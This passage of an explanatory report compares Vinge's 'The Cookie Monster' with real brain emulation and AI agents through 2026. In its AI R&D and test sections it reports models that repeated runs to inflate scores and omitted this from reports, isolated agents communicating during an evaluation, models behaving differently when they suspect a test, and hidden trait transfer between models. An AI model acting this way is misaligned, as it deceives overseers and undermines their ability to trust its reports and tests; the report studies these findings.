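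The map has improved since then. Eon's model lacked the ventral nerve cord, the fly's equivalent of a spinal cord. In June 2026 *Nature* published a connectome that includes it. The Transmitter's *Local circuit loops within body control fly behavior, new ‘embodied’ connectome reveals* describes local circuits that challenge the idea of central control. If that is right, a brain-only emulation leaves out part of what produces behaviour. After a map of a male fly's complete central nervous system was released, programmers connected it to video games, including *Doom* and *Beat Saber*. The neuroscientist Patrick Mineault examined these demonstrations in *Are flies playing Beat Saber?* (2026) and wrote, "We have not uploaded flies." He reported that the *Beat Saber* fly's programmer had described it as overtrained on one track and unable to transfer its skill to others.

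### Computing power

Reich's computer has a trillion usable qubits and works at room temperature. Google's Willow chip, announced in December 2024, has 105 qubits and runs close to absolute zero. In 2025, physicists at Caltech held about 6,100 atoms in an array as qubits. Reich's machine has about 160 million times as many.

Emulation probably does not need quantum hardware, and all the brain models above run on ordinary chips. The web version of *State of Brain Emulation 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons et al., 2025) estimates that emulating a human brain needs 1 to 3 petabytes of memory and about 10 billion billion operations a second. A leading AI chip of 2025 holds 288 gigabytes, so that much memory would take 3,500 to 10,400 chips. Moving data between so many chips is harder than doing the arithmetic.

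A team led by Lu has run a network of 86 billion simple neurons on 14,012 graphics chips. It ran 65 to 119 times slower than a living brain, so running it 1,000 times faster than a living brain would require a machine 65,000 to 119,000 times faster. Brain scans supplied only the density of neurons in each small region and the odds of a connection between regions, so the network did not reproduce any particular person's brain.

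### Why AI came first

By December 2026, AI systems did a great deal of paid mental work and emulations did none, so Vinge's premise that emulation would come before AI has failed even more clearly than his date. Ellen says only that Reich's theories offer no route to true AI. She may be right, since copying a brain does not require knowing how to design one, but other people found another route. Vinge's 1993 essay, which listed computers that wake up and left out copied brains, was a better guide than his novella.

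Hanson made the same mistake at greater length. He expected ems to arrive perhaps within a century, when AI would still be "less than halfway to human level abilities". He had asked AI researchers how far their own specialities had progressed towards human ability in twenty years. A typical answer was 5 to 10%, which implies that reaching human level would take two to four centuries. This method assumed that each speciality would progress separately, but large language models then advanced many of them at once. Ems have not arrived, so his forecast could technically still come true, but only if AI lost abilities it already has.

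AI developers had an easier target than brain emulation researchers. Zanichelli and colleagues distinguish a simulation, which only has to match a system's outputs, from an emulation, which must also reproduce the internal causes. Developers of language models need only the outputs, and people had already written trillions of words of text to train on. Any internal arrangement that predicts the text will do, whereas an emulator has to recover one particular arrangement from tissue, at great expense. Training also gets around Vinge's worry about organising the parts, because it organises them without anyone understanding how.

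Investment went mainly to AI, the easier problem, because even a mediocre language model can find customers, while a map of 1% of a brain is of interest mainly to scientists. The 2025 report estimates that fewer than 500 people worldwide work directly on brain emulation. They depend on AI to trace neurons, so AI, which Vinge's characters thought impossible, has become a tool for building the emulations they took for granted. The memo *Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition?* examines whether emulations could still arrive in time to provide trusted human thinking while others build superintelligence.

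Hanson now advises Eon. Mindplex's *So has a fruit fly been uploaded?* reports that he reposted a complaint by another adviser, Kenneth Hayworth of the Brain Preservation Foundation, who had urged the company not to claim an upload without very good evidence. The complaint was about one fly, not about whether emulation or AI would come first. Much of Hanson's economics may still hold despite the reversal. In his *Review of Robin Hanson’s The Age of Em*, Sandberg argued that workers who can be copied would transform the economy whether they were ems or AI.

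### Copies made from interviews

The closest thing to a copied person in 2026 is a language model that imitates someone based on a long interview. Joon Sung Park and colleagues tested this approach in *Generative Agent Simulations of 1,000 People* (2024). An AI interviewed 1,052 Americans about their lives and opinions for about two hours each. The researchers then gave each transcript to a language model and asked it to answer surveys and play economic games as that person would.

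People are not perfectly consistent, so the participants answered the same questions again two weeks later. The researchers divided how often the model matched each person's answers by how often that person repeated them. On the General Social Survey, a long-running questionnaire about American attitudes, the model matched about 69% of answers and the participants repeated about 81% of their own, which gives a score of 0.85. Models given only a person's demographic details scored 0.71, so much of the accuracy came from demographics. In the economic games, the interview-based copies scored only 0.66.

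A later test by Tianyi Peng and colleagues (2025) had less favorable results. They built "digital twins" from people's answers to hundreds of questions and compared them with the same people in 19 new studies. The average correlation between twin and human was only about 0.2.

Even a perfect score would not make these copies emulations, because an interview contains far less information than the brain of the person interviewed. Zanichelli and colleagues give the example of a model trained on someone's diary. If asked about a childhood memory that the diary never mentions, the model would probably make up an answer, whereas an emulation would remember the event or report that it could not. A copy of Dixie Mae made from an interview would recognise the childhood secret in the insulting email only if she had told the interviewer about it.

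## AI agents in the story's jobs, 2023–2026

By December 2026, organisations were using language models for some paid work in every job Vinge gave his copies. Some of these models only answer questions or score papers. Others work as AI agents, which use tools over many steps to finish a task.

### Customer support

In February 2024 the Swedish payments company Klarna announced that an assistant built with OpenAI had handled 2.3 million conversations in its first month. That was two-thirds of Klarna's customer service chats and, by the company's estimate, the work of 700 full-time staff. In May 2025 its chief executive, Sebastian Siemiatkowski, told Bloomberg that Klarna had paid too much attention to cost, that quality had suffered and that it was hiring people again. But Klarna kept the assistant, and by that November it said the software was doing the work of 853 people. In August 2025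 the Commonwealth Bank of Australia withdrew 45 job cuts that it had linked to a new voice bot, and admitted that it still needed the staff.

The most careful study measured software that helps human staff. *Generative AI at Work* (Erik Brynjolfsson, Danielle Li and Lindsey Raymond, 2025) followed 5,172 customer-support workers as their employer gradually introduced an AI assistant that suggested replies. Workers with the assistant resolved 15% more issues per hour on average. Novices improved the most, while the best workers became slightly faster but did slightly lower-quality work.

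Reich's resets keep his workers cheerful but discard their experience. The study suggests that experience is valuable in this job, since the assistant had learned from past conversations and helped newcomers catch up. A company using a language model can avoid this trade-off by training the model on years of good answers and still starting every conversation with no memory of rude customers.

### Marking exams

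Ellen's group marks 107 exam books by hand. Gerd Kortemeyer and colleagues at ETH Zurich gave AI a similar job, grading a thermodynamics exam that 252 students had taken, and reported the results in *Grading Assistance for a Handwritten Thermodynamics Exam Using Artificial Intelligence* (2024). Reading the handwriting was the hardest part, and the AI was worse at judging hand-drawn diagrams than derivations. It was precise when it identified a pass, but people still had to mark the exams it failed.

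Essays are closer to what Ellen marks. Tamara Tate and colleagues compared ChatGPT with trained human markers on about 1,800 school essays in *Can AI Provide Useful Holistic Essay Scoring?* (2024). ChatGPT's score fell within one point of the human's for 76% to 89% of essays, depending on the batch. It matched exactly about 40% of the time, while two humans matched each other about half the time. Both studies used models that are now more than two years old, so current ones probably do better. An examiner can also start a new conversation for each essay, so that the model marks the hundredth in the same state as the first, which Ellen's group cannot do.

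### Surveillance

In June 2025 Anthropic announced Claude Gov, a version of its Claude models for US national security agencies. The company listed intelligence analysis among its uses and said the models refused less often when handling classified material. There is little public evidence of how well they do the job, because the customers keep their results secret.

The public argument has been about which uses of AI are permitted. Anthropic asked the Pentagon for assurances that it would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions and designated the company a supply-chain risk. Two court decisions followed (Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer, *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld*, 2026). In August 2026 a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation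 for Anthropic's speech. In September a federal appeals court upheld the Pentagon's designation by two votes to one, accepting the argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its own models was a security risk. Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case, but the ruling still stood in mid-November.

Vinge foresaw the customer and the work, but not that a seller would go to court over how the customer could use the seller's workers. Reich would hardly have understood why a seller would do that.

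### Research on the next model

Rob and Danny improve the machine that runs them. The closest real equivalent is an AI company that uses its models to build better ones. Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* describes agents that already run code and delegate hours of work to other agents. In its account, models will build and train their successors at some unspecified date in the future.

The best outside evidence comes from *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models. Anthropic gave METR internal data and let it interview employees over about 11 weeks. METR estimated that Anthropic's models were improving on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that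 METR confidently ruled out faster growth in training compute as the cause and guessed that the main cause was AI itself.

The estimate has a wide margin of error. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), progress on Anthropic's index of benchmark scores accelerated 1.9-fold, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8, and varying the method gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. METR thought AI might account for about 80% of the acceleration. On the simplest interpretation, progress without AI's help would have been about 1.2 times as fast as before, instead of about twice as fast. Anthropic's employees disagreed about AI's share, and the company redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

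METR also reviewed Anthropic's August risk report in *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026). METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from Anthropic's July models was low, but found it plausible that the models had already crossed the company's early warning threshold for automated research.

None of this means the models can replace Rob. METR understood that AI could not yet make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of training without human help. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes a direct test of this ability by the research group Epoch AI. Epoch AI gave GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Fable 5 each 3,000 hours of graphics-chip time and asked them to invent a training technique. It compared the results with a recent human invention that neither model had seen. Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain,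 after adjusting for how much it slowed training, and Fable 5 achieved nothing useful.

Both models also oversold their results. They repeated nearly identical training runs until chance produced a better score, and their logs showed that they recognised what this would do. Sol's report omitted the repeats. Reich would have had trouble with researchers like these, because he relies on each Rob's design being as good as Rob reports. Newer models whose training data probably included the human paper still failed to match it, so part of the difficulty lies in carrying out an idea.

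The two findings are compatible because METR measured a company in which people and AI work together, while Epoch AI had models work on an open problem without people. Reich's researcher never improves, since every run starts with the Rob of September 2011 and only the computer gets better. But an AI company such as Anthropic also replaces the worker with a new model, which can learn during training from what earlier models found.

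### Paid work that agents still fail

Reich chose jobs that suited his workers, so agents' success in those jobs could make them look more capable than they are. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues, 2025) describes a broader test built from real freelance projects. An agent succeeds when evaluators judge its work at least as good as the human professional's. According to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*, the test has 240 projects worth $144,000 in total, an average of $600 each. The projects include architecture, animation, audio and data analysis.

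When the index came out in October 2025, the best agent succeeded on 2.5% of the projects. The Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation* later reported 15.8% for Claude Fable 5. In November 2026, Anthropic reported 41.3% for its successor, Claude Fable 5.2, working at high effort, and about 21% for OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. If all 240 projects counted, Fable 5.2 succeeded on about 99 and failed on about 141, while the best agent a year earlier would have failed on 234.

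### One model, many instances

A language model's abilities are stored in its weights, the billions of numbers that training adjusts. A company can load one set of weights onto many machines and run thousands of instances at once, each with its own conversation or task. Clark's *My agents are working. Are yours?* quotes the engineer Eric Drexler, who describes models "copied across machines, proliferating into thousands of distinct roles and configurations".

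Ellen's phrase "stateless servers" describes these systems almost literally. Waites (2026) explains in *The Agent That Doesn't Know Itself* that a model takes in one sequence of text and puts out another. Its weights do not change during a conversation, so it can seem to remember the user's last message only if the surrounding software supplies that message again with the new one. The model need not run between messages, so waiting for a slow customer takes no computation, whereas Dixie Mae would have to wait through hours of subjective time.

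| | Vinge's copies | AI agents |
|---|---|---|
| What the owner saves | A scan of one person | Weights trained on the writing of millions |
| Where knowledge stops | The day of the recruitment test | The end of the training data |
| What carries over | Reich's files and the hidden record | Notes, memory files and saved conversations |
| Training for the job | Support staff repeat it in every run | Done once, then shared by all instances |
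| Who sells the work | One professor, in secret | Many companies, openly |

Agents need something like the story's cookie for long tasks. In *Effective Harnesses for Long-Running Agents* (2025), Anthropic compared such tasks to a project staffed by engineers who work in shifts and arrive with no memory of the previous shift. It had each agent leave a progress file and a history of its changes for the next agent to read before starting. The agents' owner wants these notes and can read them, so they are closer to the files Reich passes to Rob than to the record Rob hides from Reich.

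Software companies also reset their agents for the same reason Reich resets his workers. Tunguz, in *Mary, Mary, quite contrary, how long do your agents live?*, asks whether an agent that manages somebody's calendar should run for years or start again each day. He warns that long sessions decay as the conversation grows and the model's attention gets worse. A fresh instance with good notes can do better than one that has been working all week. Providers have removed the waste in Reich's system, where support workers relive six days of training, because they can store the processed form of long instructions and start each instance from there. When Anthropic introduced this in 2024, reading the stored text cost a tenth of the normal price.

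Information can also pass between models without the owner intending it. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Alex Cloud, Minh Le and colleagues gave a model a preference for owls, had it write lists of numbers, and trained a second model on the lists. The second model came to favour owls too, even though the researchers had filtered out any reference to owls. The effect appeared only when both models started from the same or closely matched weights. The insulting email Dixie Mae receives works for a similar reason, since nobody else would react to it as she does. In August 2026 METR reported that supposedly isolated agents had communicated with one another during an evaluation at OpenAI.

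Some writers now apply Hanson's ideas to AI workers. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel made much the same argument about training costs in "What Fully Automated Firms Will Look Like" (2025), in which a company copies its best AI engineer with every skill intact. In one recent story, more than 12,000 AI agents earn credits by solving mathematical problems and pay to keep files from one half-hour to the next. The author took one group's business from Hanson's *The Age of Em*.

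Vinge's readers have mostly looked for parallels with current AI in his other works. *LLMs through the eyes of Vinge* describes anticipations of language models in his Zones of Thought novels, which are set in a distant future among the stars. Similar comparisons with "The Cookie Monster" are hard to find, so the parallels drawn here are this report's own, not Vinge's or his critics'.

### How fast an instance works

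Models produce text in tokens, which average about three-quarters of an English word. Take 60 tokens a second as a plausible rate for a large commercial model, which makes 2,700 words a minute. Clare-Marie Karat and colleagues found in 1999 that people composing at a keyboard managed about 19 words a minute. The speed-up is then:

(60 × 0.75 × 60) / 19 ≈ 142

Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) describes a fast mode that produces tokens up to 2.5 times as quickly. This would raise a rate of 60 tokens a second to 150, or about 355 times human writing speed. The story's speed-up of 1,000 would take roughly 420 tokens a second, which specialised hardware had already passed by 2025. That year the chip company Cerebras ran gpt-oss-120B, the larger of the two open models OpenAI released in August, at about 3,000 tokens a second, more than 7,000 times human writing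 speed.

Anthropic charges 6 cents at normal speed and 12 cents in fast mode for about 1,520 tokens, the amount a person composes in an hour. Hanson expected an hour of an em's thought to cost about the same at any ordinary speed, so customers in his scenario would have less reason than Anthropic's to accept a slow worker.

An agent's writing speed overstates how quickly it gets work done, because it also writes reasoning nobody needs, waits for programs to finish and makes mistakes. Jack Clark, who works at Anthropic, set several agents to write research reports before a hike and read them afterwards. He estimated that each would have taken him a week. If a working week is 40 hours and the hike lasted five, each report was finished at least eight times faster than he could have written it, and the agents produced several at once.

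The gain shrinks again when the work depends on other people. Under a post by Thomas Kwa about research speed at Anthropic, one commenter considered researchers who spend half their time coding. If every piece of code needs a fixed amount of other work, even instant coding can only double their output. Reich avoids this limit by speeding up everything a researcher does. But he still has to build each new computer in real time, and the story allows him remarkably little time for this.

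### What the workers know

Companies usually tell a model that it is an AI, often in the first line of its instructions. Reich never tells his workers what they are, and there are few real examples of his approach. In February 2025, programmers found one in instructions inside Windsurf, a coding tool. The instructions described the model as a human coder who desperately needed money for a mother's cancer treatment and could earn a billion dollars by pretending to be an AI. In this scenario, the coder's predecessor had been killed for careless work. An engineer at the company said that the text was only for research and that no product used it.

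There was some reason to try this, since Cheng Li and colleagues had found in 2023 that adding emotional phrases to a request, such as a remark that the answer mattered to the user's career, improved several models' scores. Still, an invented sick mother is a much less elaborate fiction than Reich's perfect campus, and most companies get good work without telling their models such a story.

Researchers deceive models more often in safety tests, where they invent an employer, a crisis and a chance to misbehave. Models sometimes notice that they are being tested. In *Large Language Models Often Know When They Are Being Evaluated* (2025), Joe Needham and colleagues showed models 1,000 transcripts, some from tests and some from real use. Given one of each, the best model would rate the test transcript as more likely to be a test about 83% of the time, compared with 92% for people. Both did better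 when the transcripts showed agents at work.

In 2025 Anthropic found the same tendency in Claude Sonnet 4.5, which remarked that it might be in a test in about 13% of the transcripts from one set of automated tests. When researchers suppressed the internal activity linked to this suspicion, the model misbehaved more often in some cases. Good behaviour in a test is therefore weaker evidence of good behaviour elsewhere than it appears to be. Hanson similarly expected ems that suspected a test to be on their best behaviour.

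The story's mismatched dates have a closer counterpart in language models. A model's knowledge stops when its training data does, and every new instance starts from that point, however much time has passed. In November 2025 Andrej Karpathy, a co-founder of OpenAI, tried Google's Gemini 3 with its web search switched off. It insisted that the year was 2024 and dismissed the news articles he showed it as fakes. It accepted the date only when he turned search on. Vinge's graders, working from the same sort of clue, correctly conclude that their own world is false, whereas Gemini wrongly suspected Karpathy's.

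### Whether a reset can harm an instance

In *Taking AI Welfare Seriously* (2024), Robert Long, Jeff Sebo and colleagues argue that there is a realistic chance some AI systems will soon be conscious, or have goals of their own in a sense that matters morally. They do not claim that any current system meets either condition. They advise companies to take the question seriously, assess their models and prepare policies before the matter becomes urgent.

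Mustafa Suleyman, who runs Microsoft's AI division, replied to this line of thought in an August 2025 essay, *We Must Build AI for People; Not to Be a Person*. He sees no evidence that today's models are conscious and fears that people will campaign for the rights of software that only seems conscious. He wants companies to avoid making software seem conscious. A reader of the newsletter The Algorithmic Bridge made a narrower objection, that the claim that models "die for real" when they lose a conversation projects human ideas of death and memory onto a mathematical process.

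The reader's objection is partly fair, since losing a conversation does harm only if there is someone to lose it. Vinge's copies are an easy case because they have the memories and wishes of people who certainly mind losing a year. Sandberg's rule for emulations relies on that resemblance. A language model produces output like that of human minds but does not copy any one brain, so its complaints are poor evidence that it has interests. A developer could train it either to complain about being reset or to accept it calmly.

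Anthropic has taken some precautions anyway. It began a research programme on model welfare in April 2025, and that August it let two Claude models end persistently abusive conversations. In November 2025 it promised to keep the weights of every publicly released model for as long as the company exists, and to interview each model about its preferences before retiring it.

The promise protects against the permanent loss of a model, but it offers little to an instance. Reich also keeps the saved copies of Rob and Dixie Mae and could restart either of them whenever he liked, but they lose everything since the save at each reset. If instances have an interest in keeping what they would lose this way, the closest thing to protection would be to save their conversations as well as their weights, and to ask them before the work starts whether they mind how it will end.
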